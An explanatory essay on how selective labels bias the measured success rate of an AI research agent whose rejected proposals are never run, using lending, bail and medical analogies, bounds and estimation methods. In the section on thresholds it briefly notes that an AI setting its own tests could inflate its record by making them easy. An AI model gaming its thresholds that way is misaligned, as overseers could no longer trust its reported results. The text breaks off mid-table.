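# Scoring an AI researcher when its rejected proposals are never tried

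## Why a rejected proposal leaves no result

Data has selective labels when the outcome of a case is visible only if an earlier decision let the case go ahead. A lender finds out whether the borrowers it approved repay their loans, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Similarly, a judge sees whether defendants released before trial return to court, but not whether those kept in jail would have returned. In both cases, the recorded outcomes come only from people already judged an acceptable risk, so they can be a poor guide to everyone else.

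The same gap appears when an AI system proposes research and people decide which proposals to run. Suppose the system recommends a new way of training a model. An overseer, who has authority to approve or reject the proposal, rejects it and runs something else. Nobody then finds out whether the AI was right. After a year, the people deciding how far to trust the AI see a success rate based only on proposals that overseers liked enough to approve.

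The name "selective labels" comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), in which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues asked how to tell whether an algorithm would make better decisions than the people whose decisions had produced the data. Their best-known case was bail, where they used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Medical researchers had known the problem for decades as verification bias. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) explain in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy are biased when doctors establish the true diagnosis only in the patients they chose to examine further. School admissions and hiring have the same problem.

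When overseers approve a research proposal and it fails, the AI's mistake is visible, but if they reject one that would have worked, nobody sees their mistake because the proposal is never tried. Lending has the same imbalance. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a microlending company that wanted to know whether machine learning could improve on its loan officers. When the model would have refused a loan that an officer had made, he could check the repayment data to see whether the borrower defaulted. He had no such data for applicants the model would have accepted but the officer had refused, since they never received a loan.

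### Who sets research directions in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company's researchers use AI agents, states that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The company says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention.

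OpenAI also sorted the text its coding agents produced by type of work, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. That figure is weaker evidence than the plain statement that people choose the priorities, because planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. A decision to drop one line of research for another may take a paragraph, while the code that follows takes thousands of lines.

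Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes a similar division of labour, in which people supply the goal and Anthropic's model Claude can increasingly find the method. It says large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose. In one example, a project tested whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and recovered roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

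Later figures show how quickly the rest of the work is being automated. In September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much AI research and development AI itself performs. Claude "led" about 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and it collaborated or did more in over 90%. It ran none of the work fully autonomously. These details come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), which also describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Claude investigated how each kind of task gets done, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. "Leading" here means completing most of a task under human supervision, from a high-level prompt that a person writes.

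Anthropic's description of its human staff suggests one way an AI system might gain more freedom over its research. New employees fix a bug that someone else has specified, more experienced ones receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. An employer gives a person more responsibility after seeing how they handled what they had. For an AI system, the natural equivalent is a track record of its proposals. But more freedom would mean running the sort of proposals that overseers used to reject, and the track record contains no results for those.

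### The worked example

Later sections also use the following invented example. An AI submits 200 research proposals. The overseers approve 120, of which 48 succeed, and reject the other 80. Of the rejected proposals, 16 would have succeeded if somebody had run them, but the overseers don't know this number. At the time of rejection, they mark 40 proposals as borderline and 40 as clear rejections. In place of each rejected proposal, they run some other piece of work, called the alternative.

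| Group | Number | Successes | Success rate | Can the overseers see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved proposals | 120 | 48 | 40% | Yes |
| Rejected, borderline | 40 | 12 | 30% | No |
| Rejected, clear | 40 | 4 | 10% | No |
| All rejected proposals | 80 | 16 | 20% | No |
| All proposals | 200 | 64 | 32% | No |
| Alternatives to the rejected proposals | 80 | 20 | 25% | Yes |

A little notation helps. Let Y be the outcome of a proposal if someone runs it: 1 for a success, 0 for a failure. Let D be the decision: 1 if the overseer approves, 0 if the overseer rejects. The observed outcome is Y when D = 1 and a blank when D = 0. The overseers can therefore calculate P(Y = 1 | D = 1), the success rate among approved proposals, which is 48 out of 120, or 40%. What they would like to know is P(Y = 1), the success rate of everything the AI proposed, which is 64 out of 200, or 32%. The two are related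 as follows:

P(Y = 1) = P(D = 1) × P(Y = 1 | D = 1) + P(D = 0) × P(Y = 1 | D = 0)

0.32 = 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.20

The overseers know every number on the right except the final 0.20.

De-Arteaga and colleagues explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that an algorithm trained on observed outcomes estimates how likely an event is for a person about whom a human has already predicted it, rather than for any given person. In the research case, the 40% is the success rate of ideas that the AI proposed and an overseer also believed in, so it measures the AI and the overseer together.

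Rearranging the formula shows that the visible success rate exceeds the true one by the share of proposals rejected, multiplied by the difference in success rate between approved and rejected proposals. Here that is 0.4 × (0.40 − 0.20), or 8 percentage points. The gap grows as overseers get better at telling good proposals from bad. If they never made a mistake, every approved proposal would succeed and the visible rate would be 100%, whether the AI's ideas were mostly excellent or mostly useless. If they chose at random, there would be no gap on average, and if they tended to reject the best ideas, the AI would look worse than it is.

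Some technical papers, including *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), write the observed label as the true label multiplied by a selection indicator. The product is 0 both for a case that failed and for a case that nobody selected. Storing the indicator alongside the product keeps the two distinguishable. If a spreadsheet stores only the product, all 80 rejections count as failures, and the success rate comes out as 48 in 200, or 24%.

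### Why the reason for the blank matters

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) points out that selective labels are a special case of missing data. Statisticians classify missing data by what caused the gap, usually with terms that go back to Donald Rubin's work in 1976.

In the simplest case, chance alone determines which proposals are rejected, and their outcomes are "missing completely at random". If the overseers had chosen the 120 approvals at random, the approved proposals would be a fair sample of all 200. About 38 of them would succeed, and the visible success rate would be close to the true 32%.

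Outcomes are called "missing at random", a confusing term, when the decision to approve or reject a proposal depends only on features in the record. Suppose the overseers reject proposals purely on estimated compute, and they record the estimate. Proposals that need more compute may well succeed more or less often than those that need less, so the overall success rate among approved proposals can mislead. But among proposals with the same estimate, the ones that ran are a fair stand-in for the ones that did not. An analyst can therefore work out the success rate at each compute level and average these rates, weighting each by the number of proposals the AI made at that level. This requires the overseers to approve at least some proposals at every level, a condition statisticians call overlap. If they never approve anything above a certain level, the record has no results from which to judge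 the proposals above it. In the worked example, no approved proposal is marked borderline or clear, so the record has no results from which to judge proposals with those marks.

Trouble arises when the decision also depends on something the overseer knew but nobody recorded, because the outcomes are then "missing not at random". D'Amour calls these unrecorded inputs "intangibles". An overseer may remember that a colleague tried something similar two years ago and gave up, or may have unrecorded doubts about a dataset. Two proposals can then look identical in the record but have quite different prospects, and the overseer approves one and rejects the other because of that difference.

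Schubert and colleagues show how badly this can mislead. They studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to find patients with dangerously reduced blood flow to the heart. Some forms of the disease don't show up on an ECG. Doctors suspect them from symptoms or blood tests, which the model isn't given, and send those patients for an invasive examination. A patient who gets the examination despite an unremarkable ECG is therefore quite likely to be ill.

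In their simulation, a patient with the least suspicious ECG gets the examination with probability 0.815 if they have the hidden form of the disease and 0.135 if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the odds of hidden disease are then about six times as high among examined patients as among all patients with that ECG, and about a fifth as high among unexamined patients. With the most suspicious ECG, both probabilities are 0.9, so the odds are the same whether or not a patient was examined. As a result, a harmless-looking ECG becomes associated with disease, but only among examined patients.

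The real data followed the same pattern. Schubert and colleagues measured how well three models ranked patients by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among patients who had the examination, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 at predicting who would need a procedure to restore blood flow. Among untested patients, they scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting serious cardiac events within 30 days, worse than guessing. Some of the drop may come from the change of outcome, which was needed because untested patients have no coronary findings to compare. However, models trained on forms of the disease that do show on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709, which suggests that the change of outcome doesn't fully explain the drop.

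A research record can go wrong in the same way. An overseer will usually approve a proposal that looks weak on paper only if they know something in its favour, so the weak-looking proposals that ran may have done surprisingly well. Someone who reads the record later could conclude that weak-looking proposals are good bets and start approving ones that have nothing in their favour. Nobody can tell from the record alone whether it has this problem, because the outcomes needed to compare the rejected proposals with the approved ones they resemble are missing.

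### How research differs from lending

Lending is in some ways the easier case, because a refused application has no outcome worth measuring. The notation that D'Amour describes assigns it a fixed value, which is then ignored. When an overseer rejects a proposal, an alternative usually runs, and it succeeds or fails. Whether the proposal would have worked is a separate question from whether it would have beaten the alternative. An alternative's success does not show that the proposal it replaced would have failed. In the worked example, the 80 rejected proposals would have produced 16 successes and the alternatives produced 20, a net gain of four. If every success is worth the same, the present arrangement does better, with 68 successes against the 64 that would have come from letting the AI run all 200 proposals. The overseers still made individual mistakes in rejecting the 16 proposals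 that would have worked.

Success in research is also a matter of degree. A training method may deliver a third of the improvement the AI predicted, or work well on small models but less well on large ones. Somebody has to choose the cut-off for success before the decision on the proposal, because a cut-off chosen later will be influenced by what happened. The worked example assumes that every proposal has such a cut-off, called a registered threshold.

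*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two readings of an unseen label. Either the label exists for every case but is hidden, or it comes into being only when the decision-maker accepts the case. The first reading suits a proposal that specifies its code, data and threshold, since any competent team would get much the same result. The second better suits a loose suggestion to "look into" some topic, since the result would depend on who took it up and how long they persisted. There may be no single fact about whether such a suggestion "would have worked". The 16 hidden successes in the example depend on the first reading.

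Sometimes another team later tries a rejected idea. The result is useful evidence, but the later team may have better models and more computing power, so its success does not prove that the idea would have worked when it was first proposed. The rejected ideas that get tried are also the ones another team found promising, so they are still a selected sample.

The statistical methods make two further assumptions that fit research poorly. D'Amour sets them out in discussing work by Ben-Michael and colleagues. The first is that the outcome of a case depends on the decision made about it but not on how anyone reached that decision. The second is that the outcome doesn't depend on decisions about other cases. A borrower's repayment may come close to meeting both. But a research team that argued against a project and then has to run it may give up early, and one successful project can make another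 pointless or possible.

Finally, an overseer may reject a proposal that everyone expects to work because it costs too much or is unsafe to run. OpenAI's report describes research held back for safety, though the case did not involve AI proposals. In August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the company required work on the model to move to more secure environments. The following week, the computing allocation for Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the decline, so alternatives ran in this case too. The Astra experiments that did not run had not lost their scientific promise. If an overseer rejects an AI's proposal for safety reasons and the record lists it only as "rejected", readers may mistake it for a bad idea even if the overseer doubted only its safety.

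## What to record before the decision, and what the record alone can show

A record containing only "rejected" is hard to repair later. Months after the decision, the overseer may have forgotten the reason or, after watching the alternative succeed, may remember the proposal as weaker than it looked at the time. Seven entries prevent most of these problems, and most of them can be written before the decision. The overseer adds the reason and the alternative when making the decision, before any work starts.

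| What to record | What the entry contains | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The AI's own text, with the data, code and method | Small tests of rejected proposals, and outside judgements about them |
| Registered threshold | One statistic, a direction and a cut-off | Any comparison of success rates, since people can move the cut-off after seeing the result |
| The AI's forecast | The probability that the result will pass the threshold | Scoring the AI's forecasts |
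| Reviewer | Who decided, and how the proposal reached them | Comparing strict and lenient reviewers |
| Approval probability | The odds, if a lottery decides; otherwise the features an analyst needs to estimate it | Inverse-probability weighting, which lets each observed result stand for similar proposals that did not run |
| Reason for rejection | Merit, cost, safety or duplication, with anything the overseer knows that is not in the proposal | Estimating missing outcomes from similar approved proposals |
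| Alternative | What ran instead, its cost and its own threshold | Working out whether the rejection gained or lost anything |

The proposal and its threshold take the most work to write down. One usable template is the form in Kanke's *rTaste* (2026), a study of AI systems that propose small machine-learning experiments. Each entry names one hypothesis and the closest earlier work, lists the data and code required, and describes the method fully enough for an engineer to follow from the entry alone. The proposer also commits to a single statistic, explains how to calculate it, and gives the value it must pass. The form seems detailed enough, since other AI systems got a result from 412 of 415 entries with access to the paper that inspired the proposals but not to the proposer's reasoning.

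The record should give a specific reason for each rejection, not just a label such as "low priority". *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* derives only a range of possible answers when decision-makers may act on unrecorded information. To get a single figure, it has to assume that outcomes are missing at random and that there is overlap. If an overseer writes "a colleague tried this in 2024 and gave up", an analyst can take account of knowledge that would otherwise have stayed private.

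### A range that needs no assumptions

Even if the overseers fill in all seven entries every time, the worked example still has 80 missing outcomes. The most cautious response is to calculate the answer under both extremes. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains this method, which he first proposed in 1989. Write q for the success rate that the rejected proposals would have had. The formula from the previous section becomes:

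P(Y = 1) = 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × q = 0.24 + 0.4q

From the record alone, q could be anything from 0 to 1. The AI's success rate could therefore be anywhere from 24% (48 out of 200), if every rejected proposal would have failed, to 64% (128 out of 200), if every one would have worked. This range includes the true rate of 32%.

This range is 40 percentage points wide, which is the share of proposals that the overseers rejected. In any such record, the width equals the share rejected, so overseers who approve 90% of proposals leave a range of 10 points. Keeping the record for longer doesn't narrow the range. With 2,000 proposals and the same rates of approval and success, the overseers would see 480 successes among 1,200 approvals, and the range would still run from 24% to 64%. Manski calls this a problem of identification, as opposed to sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate.

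Learning the outcome of a rejected proposal narrows the range by half a percentage point, whether it succeeds or fails, so results for 20 of the 80 would cut the width from 40 points to 30. Those 20 need not be a fair sample, because the calculation assumes nothing about the other 60. The overseers could choose the cheapest ones to run.

The choice matters more if the overseers worry about rare disasters rather than the average outcome. *Hidden Tails* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the average loss among the worst cases. It ranks missing outcomes by how much observing each one would reduce uncertainty about that loss, per unit of cost.

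A worst-case range can settle some questions even when it is wide, despite an old complaint that such ranges are too wide to use. Manski recounts that the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a conservative treatment of survey non-response in 1954, and that Cochran later decided the resulting error figures were too large to be useful. Even so, if a laboratory would give the AI more freedom at any success rate above 20%, the record is already good enough, and if it requires 70%, the AI has fallen short. If it requires 30%, the laboratory has to add an assumption or run some of the rejected proposals.

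### Adding assumptions one at a time

A natural assumption is that rejected proposals would have done no better than approved ones. In the example, q then cannot exceed 0.40, so the upper limit falls to 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.40, or 40%, and the range becomes 24% to 40%. Under this assumption, the visible success rate of 40% is the best the AI could have done.

The assumption is reasonable if the overseers choose on merit and do so at least as well as a lottery would. It can fail if they prefer familiar ideas to good ones, or if they reject promising work because of cost or safety. Suppose they rejected ten of the 80 proposals for cost or safety alone. An analyst could allow that all ten might have succeeded and apply the assumption only to the other 70, which would have produced at most 28 successes. The upper limit becomes (48 + 10 + 28) out of 200, or 43%. The resulting range is only slightly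 wider and much easier to defend, but the analyst can calculate it only if the overseers recorded their reasons.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption shrinks the range. For the worked example, the report might look like this:

| Assumption about the rejected proposals | The AI's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 24% to 64% |
| The 70 rejected on merit would have done no better than approved ones | 24% to 43% |
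| All 80 would have done no better than approved ones | 24% to 40% |
| Also, the 40 clear rejections would have succeeded at most half as often as approved ones | 24% to 36% |
| All 80 would have succeeded exactly as often as approved ones | 40% |

The bottom row gives the table's only precise answer, which is also its only wrong one. Anyone who reports 40% as the AI's success rate without comment is relying on that row's assumption that the rejected proposals would have succeeded as often as the approved ones. This would mean the overseers were no better than chance at picking proposals that would succeed. Manski regards this kind of assumption as highly credible in an ideal randomised experiment and rarely credible elsewhere. Under his "Law of Decreasing Credibility", conclusions become less believable as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

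Every assumption in the table that leaves a range leaves its lower limit at 24%. Knowing who reviewed each proposal can sometimes raise that limit. In an example of Manski's, the records of three clinicians, taken separately, put the probability that patients survive at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60% and 50% to 100%. If all three treat the same kind of patient, the true probability must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. The same argument would work for research reviewers who receive similar proposals, so the record should show how each proposal reached its reviewer.

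A laboratory may have to decide while the range still extends above and below its bar. One rule Manski favours, minimax regret, is to pick the option whose worst possible error is smallest. With a bar of 30% and a range of 24% to 40%, giving the AI more freedom could be wrong by at most 6 points and refusing by at most 10, so under this rule the laboratory would give it more freedom. The rule counts a point of misplaced trust the same as a point of misplaced suspicion. A laboratory that fears what an untrustworthy AI might do with its freedom would give misplaced trust more weight.

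### rTaste: what happened when every proposal ran

Kanke's study reports outcomes that are normally missing. In October 2026, Kanke gave six AI models seven recent papers on language processing and their code. Each model worked on each paper twice, once alone and once as a team of copies, and proposed five small experiments each time. One provider refused a model's requests on one paper, which left 415 proposals. Before any experiment ran, the models stated how likely each result was to pass its registered threshold and ranked each set of five proposals by how worthwhile they were to pursue.

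Separate AI systems then attempted every experiment, whatever its rank, with at most 45 minutes for each on a machine with one GPU. A rerun on a fresh machine determined whether the result passed. Proposing and running a set of five experiments cost about $15 for a model working alone and $24 for a team.

The models' first choices passed 47% of the time and their last choices 29%, compared with about 37% for all proposals. If only the first choices had run, the observed success rate would have been about 10 percentage points too high. Without making any assumptions, someone who saw only those results could have concluded that the overall rate was between 9% and 89%. Assuming that the other proposals would do no better than the first choices would have narrowed the range to between 9% and 47%, and that assumption would have been correct here.

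Human overseers might produce a larger or smaller gap. In the study, the models ranked their own experiments and had been told that all of them would run, so a low rank had no consequences. Kanke acknowledges that a model might reason more about a ranking that decided what ran. The models also tended to rank experiments in the order they had written them. They ranked the experiment they wrote first as their top choice in 47% of sets, compared with the 20% expected if order made no difference.

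The first choices were also not clearly better research. They were no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new, a standard that 194 of the 415 proposals met. In 38% of sets, the first choice was the experiment that the study's auditors valued most, compared with 20% expected from a random pick, but taking the experiment written first did about as well.

### How thresholds and forecasts change the score

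The six models had very different pass rates, partly because they set different tests. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required one end of a confidence interval to clear the threshold, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 usually required only the estimate to clear it. Among experiments the auditors judged sound, Astra and Sol passed 25% of the time and the two Claude models 52%. Across all six models, 45% of sound experiments with a plain threshold passed, compared with 22% of those that used a confidence bound.

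In one case, four sets of proposals included a test of whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. All three reviewers, also AI models, read all four results as support for the idea. But three of the proposals had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 points and failed. If the record kept only "success" or "failure", the results would seem to disagree, even though the reviewers read them the same way.

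Ambitious experiments, those that went beyond the source paper in a non-obvious way, also passed less often. Astra and Sol proposed two thirds of them. But a low pass rate doesn't prove that the research is better, since the reviewers recommended a larger follow-up study more often for the Claude models' experiments.

Kanke's reviewers found that half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds gave informative evidence, mostly against the idea being tested. One in five of the sound experiments that passed left the question open. It therefore makes sense to record the measured value alongside the verdict. Someone other than the AI should also approve the threshold, because an AI that sets its own tests can improve its record by making them easy.

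The AI's forecast gives some protection against this, since an AI that expects to pass easily should give a high probability. Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The final column below shows the score from using the model's actual pass rate as the forecast for every proposal, though nobody could have known that rate in advance.

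| Proposing model | Thresholds on a confidence bound | Pass rate | Brier score of its forecasts | Score for always giving the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59 of 70 | 20% | 0.120 | 0.160 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 of 70 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 65 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.250 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63 of 70 | 30% | 0.169 | 0.210 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10 of 70 | 29% | 0.251 | 0.206 |
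| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0 of 70 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.236 |
| All | 137 of 415 | 37% | 0.192 | 0.233 |

Raw Brier scores are a poor way to compare models whose pass rates differ. Astra's large lead over Fable is partly due to most of Astra's proposals failing, which made their outcomes easier to predict. Astra's forecasts improve on the final column by 0.040 and Fable's by 0.026, a much smaller difference. Luna would have scored better by forecasting its pass rate every time.

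The models scored 0.192 overall, better than the 0.240 Kanke got by forecasting each paper's results from the pass rate on the other six papers. However, they showed no clear advantage over a fresh copy of themselves that saw only the paper and the five registrations. The difference was 0.006 in the proposer's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.021 in its favour to 0.009 against. Averaging the forecasts of all six models, each given only the paper and registrations, produced a score of 0.179, better than the proposers' own. A well-written entry may therefore contain most of what the AI knows about the proposal's chances. Kanke points out that the study's design may explain part of this result, because each registration had to be complete enough for someone else to carry out.

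The study has no human ratings. The three auditors were AI models, and two of them were also among the six under study. They agreed poorly on whether an experiment had followed its registration, with pairs of auditors scoring 0.09 to 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They agreed more on validity, scoring 0.44 to 0.66. When another model planted one defect in each of ten experiments, a majority of the auditors caught eight of the defects and flagged none of the original experiments.

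The judgements about soundness and value depend on these auditors. The pass rates of 47%, 29% and 37% do not, because they come from applying each threshold to the number the rerun produced. A mistake in the code could still affect the pass rates, since the rerun used the same code as the original attempt.

### Why overseers seldom notice the gap

The results that overseers see can make them too confident in their choices. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, summarise a formal model of this problem that they published in 1978. An employer gets feedback only on the people hired. Those people may do well because most applicants were good, or because the job made them better. In the model, people could gain and keep confidence in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions.

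Suppose 70% of an AI's proposals would work, and the overseers approve 120 of 200 at random. They would see about 84 successes and might well credit their own judgment, but about 56 of the 80 proposals they rejected, the same share, would also have worked. Approved projects also receive staff, computing power and attention, so approval can help cause the success that later seems to justify it.

People also seem to fill in outcomes they never see. In three experiments, *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* found support for "constructivist coding", the idea that people store an unseen outcome in memory as the one they thought most likely. For a rejected proposal, that will usually be failure. In the worked example, an overseer who remembers all 80 rejected proposals as failures is right about 64 of them but wrong about the 16 (20%) that would have worked. The overseer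 therefore believes the AI's overall success rate is 24%, the bottom of the worst-case range.

This may help to explain a seemingly contrary result in *Constructivist Coding*, the 2007 paper that introduced the idea. Elwin, Juslin, Olsson and colleagues found that people who had learned from selective feedback did not make worse decisions. Someone can sort proposals well and still badly misjudge how many good ones they reject, and deciding how far to trust an AI depends on that second judgement.

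*Living and Learning* (2012) tested such beliefs directly in two experiments where participants played recruiters. They received no feedback on the applicants they rejected and assumed these applicants were unsuitable, so participants who hired fewer people came to believe that fewer were suitable. Participants hired more people when the task was to learn than when it was to perform well, and they corrected their initial mistaken beliefs only when the task was to learn.

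Testing a judgement can cost money, though. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who thinks he can predict which customers will tip well and gives them better service. They do tip well, perhaps because of the service. To test his predictions, he would have to serve some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well, and he would lose money if his predictions were right. Einhorn and Hogarth aren't sure that people who understood this would run the test.

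## Estimating missing outcomes from past decisions

A range of 24% to 64% may be too wide to act on. An analyst can replace it with a single figure by estimating the missing outcomes from the proposals that did run. There are three main ways to do this without running any rejected proposals. Imputation fills in each missing outcome with a prediction based on similar approved proposals. Inverse-probability weighting uses each approved proposal to represent similar ones that did not run. Heckman's correction uses the pattern of approvals to estimate how much the overseers knew but did not write down.

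### Imputation and reweighting

Suppose the record in the worked example also shows whether each proposal needed a small or a large amount of compute. The overseers approved 60 of the 80 small proposals and 60 of the 120 large ones.

| Compute | Approved | Successes among approved | Rejected | Predicted successes among rejected | Approval probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 30 (50%) | 20 | 10 | 75% | 1.33 |
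| Large | 60 | 18 (30%) | 60 | 18 | 50% | 2 |
| All | 120 | 48 (40%) | 80 | 28 (35%) | 60% | |

To impute the missing outcomes, the analyst fits a model to the approved proposals. Here the model is just the success rate at each level of compute: 50% for small proposals and 30% for large ones. The analyst applies these rates to the rejected proposals and predicts 28 successes out of 80, or 35%. Adding the 48 observed successes gives 76 out of 200, so the analyst reports an overall success rate of 38%. If the record had more features, the analyst would use a regression or a machine-learning model, but the steps would be the same.

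Reweighting uses the overseers' approval rates instead. They approved 75% of small proposals, so each small one that ran counts as 1 divided by 0.75, or 1.33 proposals. They approved half the large ones, so each large one that ran counts as two. The weighted number of successes is 30 × 1.33 + 18 × 2, which is again 76. Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, describe how lenders do this with many features. Lenders fit a model that predicts whether an applicant will be accepted, sort applicants into bands by the model's score, and weight each accepted case by the ratio of all applicants to accepted ones in its band.

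The two methods agree here because they use the same two groups. In a richer record they can differ, since imputation needs a good model of outcomes and reweighting needs a good model of decisions. (Doubly robust estimation, covered in a later section, combines them.) But both make the same assumption about the rejected proposals. If X stands for the recorded features, it is:

P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0)

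The assumption is that, among proposals that look the same in the record, the rejected ones would have succeeded as often as the approved ones. This is the "missing at random" condition from the first section, and it is false in the worked example. The rejected proposals would have succeeded 20% of the time, not 35%, because the overseers could see weaknesses unrelated to compute. The 38% estimate is therefore 6 percentage points too high, only a little better than the visible rate, which is 8 points too high.

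The outcome model also has to include any recorded feature that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Crook and Banasik, following earlier work by Hand and Henley, explain that leaving one out biases the estimates. If the analyst left out compute, the model would predict 40% for every rejected proposal, and the overall estimate would go back up to 40%.

An analyst who suspects that the overseers knew more than they recorded can adjust the estimate to reflect this. One method, which lenders call parcelling, is to assume that refused applicants would have done worse than accepted ones with similar scores, and to choose how much worse. If rejected proposals would succeed three quarters as often as approved ones with the same compute, the example has 21 hidden successes and an overall rate of 34.5%. If they would succeed half as often, it has 14 and the rate is 31%. The correct ratio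 is 57%, but the analyst can't work that out from the record.

### Heckman's two-equation correction

The economist James Heckman proposed a way to estimate this hidden difference in the 1970s. His method uses one equation for the decision and another for the result:

The overseer approves if a(X) + u > 0

Result = b(X) + e

Here, a(X) is how attractive the proposal looks on the recorded features, and u is everything else that moved the overseer. Similarly, b(X) is the result that the recorded features predict, and e is everything else that affected it. The result is a measured quantity, such as an improvement in accuracy. If the overseers' unrecorded knowledge was any good, u and e tend to be high together. The method assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution, and estimates their covariance, c, in four steps:

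1. Fit the approval equation to all 200 proposals, which is possible because the record contains every decision.
2. For each approved proposal, calculate the average u it must have had to get through. This is φ(a)/Φ(a), where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. It is close to zero for a proposal that looked certain of approval, and large for one that looked hopeless and got approved anyway.
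3. Add this quantity to the regression that predicts results. Its coefficient is c.
4. Predict the result of each rejected proposal as b(X) − c × φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)). If c is positive, this is lower than the recorded features alone would suggest.

The evidence for a positive c is that weak-looking proposals did surprisingly well when they were run. As in the electrocardiogram study, the decision-makers may have known something that the record lacks. Or the analyst may have the wrong formula for b(X), and these proposals were never as weak as it implies. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) note in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* that, without further constraints, only the assumed form of the equations separates these explanations. The model is even harder to fit when outcomes are yes-or-no.

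Missing outcomes are easier to estimate when something affects the decision but not the result, such as which reviewer happened to receive the proposal. Knowing the overall rate from another source also helps. Balachandar and colleagues studied 54,746 younger women, of whom 51% had a mammogram over ten years. About 3% of the women tested received a breast cancer diagnosis, while public statistics put the overall rate at about 2%, so the rate among the untested women must have been about 1%. No such statistic exists for an AI's research proposals, because the overall rate is what the laboratory is trying to estimate.

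*Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) explains that the correction can improve on an ordinary model only if the decision-makers used information that bears on the outcome and appears in neither equation. Research overseers seem to use such information, since they talk to colleagues and remember old projects. If a lender instead followed a recorded rule exactly, u is zero for everyone and there is no covariance to estimate. Reweighting fails in this case too. If overseers approved every small proposal and rejected every large one, each approved proposal would have an approval probability of 1 and a weight of 1, so none would represent the rejected proposals.

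### Proposals with no approved counterpart

That last case is an extreme form of a common problem. Suppose 20 of the 80 rejected proposals involve experiments on human volunteers, which the overseers never approve. Reweighting can't represent these proposals, because there is no approved proposal of this kind to give extra weight to. Imputation still predicts an outcome for each by extending the pattern found among the approved proposals, and the output may not show that these predictions are less reliable. Without assumptions about their outcomes, these 20 alone widen the range for the AI's overall rate by 10 percentage points.

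How the pattern extends depends on the type of model. In Banasik and Crook's example, a relationship looks like a straight line among accepted applicants but bends among riskier ones. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, add that decision-tree models can't extrapolate beyond the feature values of accepted cases, whereas logistic regression can. So two analysts could fit the approved proposals equally well and reach very different estimates for the volunteer experiments.

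This problem is partly visible, because an analyst can list the kinds of proposal that overseers never approved and report them separately. There is no such check for unrecorded knowledge. *Beyond the Training Distribution* also says that analysts can use the data to partly test for overlap, but not to directly test whether selection depended only on recorded features. In its simulations, every estimator, including a doubly robust one, became more biased as an unrecorded factor had more influence on both selection and outcomes.

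### What lenders found when they approved loans at random

Lenders call these methods reject inference because they infer how refused applicants would have repaid. Most studies have tested the methods only on accepted loans, which leaves out the people the methods are meant to describe. Kozodoi and colleagues had better data from Monedo, an online lender. The data covered 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applications for small loans in Spain, with 2,409 recorded features for each. Monedo had also approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused.

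Among the accepted borrowers, 39% fell at least three months behind on repayment, compared with 66% in the random sample. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, so if the random sample is typical, roughly 73% to 84% of the people it refused would have defaulted.

The researchers first asked how well a lender could predict the performance of its own scoring model. They estimated performance in several ways and compared the estimates with outcomes in the random sample. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimates for two measures. The first is how well the model ranks applicants by risk, where 0.5 again means guessing, and the second is the default rate among the applicants it would accept.

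| How the lender estimates performance | Error in ranking score | Error in default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted loans only | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
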